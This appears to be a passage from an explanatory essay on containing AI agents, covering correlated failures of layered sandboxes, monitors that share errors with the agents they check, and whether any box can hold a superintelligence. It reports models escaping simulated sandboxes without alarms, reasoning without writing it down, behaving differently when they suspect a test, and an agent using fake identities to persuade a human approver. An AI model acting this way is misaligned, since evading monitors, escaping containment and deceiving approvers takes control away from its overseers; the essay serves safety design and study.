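or one in ten billion. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai were examining methods for training safe models. They concluded tentatively that many of those methods share ways of failing, but the arithmetic applies equally to sandboxes.

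A capable AI can make failures coincide even when the layers have nothing technical in common. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is very skilled at breaking software. If it is, it gets past any given layer half the time. If it isn't, it gets past one time in a thousand. The overall chance of getting past one layer is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

Multiplying this figure for three layers gives 0.051³, or about 0.013%. But the correct calculation has to treat the two cases separately:

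0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.001³ ≈ 1.25%

The true risk is almost 100 times the first estimate because the skill that defeats one layer also helps defeat the next. Testing each layer separately with an ordinary model wouldn't reveal this.

Isolation mechanisms that share a foundation can also fail together. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Two are enforced outside the machine's own kernel and would still work if the agent took full control inside the machine. The other four depend on that kernel, so they would all fail against such an agent. Anthropic keeps those four minimal and relies more on the outer two.

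A related weakness of using one model to check another is that both may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models whatever their origin. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve, and warned that this is a risk for AI monitors.

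These experiments used older models and general questions, so they don't show how often a current monitor would miss the same attack as the agent it checks. But they suggest that using a monitor from another company provides only some of the independence a designer might hope for.

Combining layers that work in different ways is the more promising approach. Suppose an existing layer fails 10% of the time. If a second layer fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, both fail together 5% of the time. If the second layer instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together only 2% of the time, so the less reliable layer is the better addition. For the literature assistant, a firewall on a separate machine would therefore probably add more protection than a second model reading the same log.

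### Weaker evidence from monitors and tests

When a layer fails, people depend on monitors to notice. AISI has been measuring how well monitors work on new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). They report that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

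AISI told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in the weakest sandbox Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and told it to escape, so the figures measure ability, not how often the model would try to escape in normal use.

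The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore also improve monitoring, because escaping it takes more steps and leaves more evidence.

Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative, because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to the same report, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

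Tests of a model's behaviour are weaker evidence if the model suspects that it is being tested. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs. A simple calculation shows why it could matter. Suppose an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a fraction r of cases, and misbehaves with probability f in the rest. The chance that n tests find nothing is

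(1 − (1 − r) × f)ⁿ

With f = 10% and 100 tests, a model that never recognised a test would pass them all about once in 38,000 attempts. If it recognised 96% of the tests, it would pass them all 67% of the time, so a clean result would hardly distinguish it from a safe model.

This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's own analysis, based on the same model's internal activity, found that suspicion of a test affected a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the tests make the model look safer than it is.

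Scripted tests of the layer avoid this problem, because their results don't depend on what any model suspects. But they can't show what the model would do with its legitimate permissions.

### Persuading the people in charge

People write the policy, approve exceptions and maintain the machines, so a component that can persuade them may not need to find a technical flaw. This has already happened on a small scale. *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that during AISI's tests an agent used fake identities to persuade a real person to approve harmful code for an open-source project that required human approval.

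Requiring several approvals helps if people judge independently. Under Guillotine's rules, five of seven administrators have to agree before a model's isolation can be relaxed. If a model could persuade each administrator with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, its chance of winning over at least five would be

21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.5%

But if one argument convinced either all seven or none of them, the chance would remain 20%. Administrators who discuss the model's argument together, or who rely on the same expert, are closer to the second case.

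Mickens and colleagues also consider that a model might persuade technicians to alter its hardware. They propose processors that show signs of tampering, and regular inspections to check that nobody has changed or added equipment.

Designers can give a component less opportunity to persuade the people who approve its requests by limiting what it can tell them. The planning model's request to add a subscriber could contain only a name and an address, with no supporting argument. The approver would then have to look up the reasons elsewhere, which takes longer. For the most important limits, designers can give no one the power to make an exception during a run.

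These measures protect the people who run the system much more than the people who read its output, because influencing readers is often the purpose of the work. For example, the research group wants the digest to change which papers its members read.

### Whether any box can hold a superintelligence

Researchers draw different conclusions from these limits, partly because they have different systems in mind.

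| Position | System in mind | Main argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering goes a long way | Current agents | Limits on access reduce the damage even when the model or a monitor fails | A very capable model might defeat several layers for the same reason |
| Dangerous models need new hardware | A model that matches or exceeds people and may be malicious | Ordinary machines share too much between the model and its supervisor | Hardware can't tell whether a permitted answer is harmful |
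| No box is enough | A superintelligence | Nobody can predict all its harms, and any communication with it is a risk | A box can refuse requests without predicting their effects |

Anthropic takes the first position for its products. It expects to release models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview more widely once defenders have strengthened important systems, but accepts that some risk will always remain. AISI's return to testing with tighter controls reflects a similar judgement. Mickens and colleagues take the second position and want the law to require Guillotine for potentially dangerous models, since the design protects nobody if developers can run such models elsewhere.

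Alfonseca and colleagues hold the third position. They admit that people already run billions of programs without proof of safety and are right to feel confident about nearly all of them. But they question whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that isolating such an AI completely would give up its benefits, and that even minimal communication with it couldn't be guaranteed safe.

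Bostrom's argument is harder to answer than the proof of undecidability. A computer that nobody can communicate with may contain any program, but it is useless. The value of a box depends on how much useful work people can get out of it at an acceptable risk, which depends on whether they can check the results.

Sandboxing can make a superintelligence's output fairly safe for some kinds of work. Suppose the system could return only proofs of theorems that people had chosen, and a small, verified program outside the sandbox checked each proof and reported only whether it was correct. The system would have almost no opportunity to persuade anyone, because nobody would read its text. A false proof would fail the check, and each answer would reveal about one bit. Flaws in the checker or the hardware would still be dangerous.

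Political or military advice has no such checker. People would have to judge it by reading it, and a superintelligence could be far better at writing convincing advice than they were at finding its flaws. An operating layer could record all of the advice and still be unable to identify which parts to block.

People also disagree about how much time there is to resolve this. Christiano (2026), who helped invent a standard method for training language models, argues in the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI may soon have large advantages over people in hacking and persuasion, and that shutting it down would be harder than it sounds. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and would probably slow development now to give security time to improve. The lectures aren't mainly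 about sandboxes, but if the forecast is right, developers could need to contain much more capable systems before anyone has built and tested hardware like Guillotine's.
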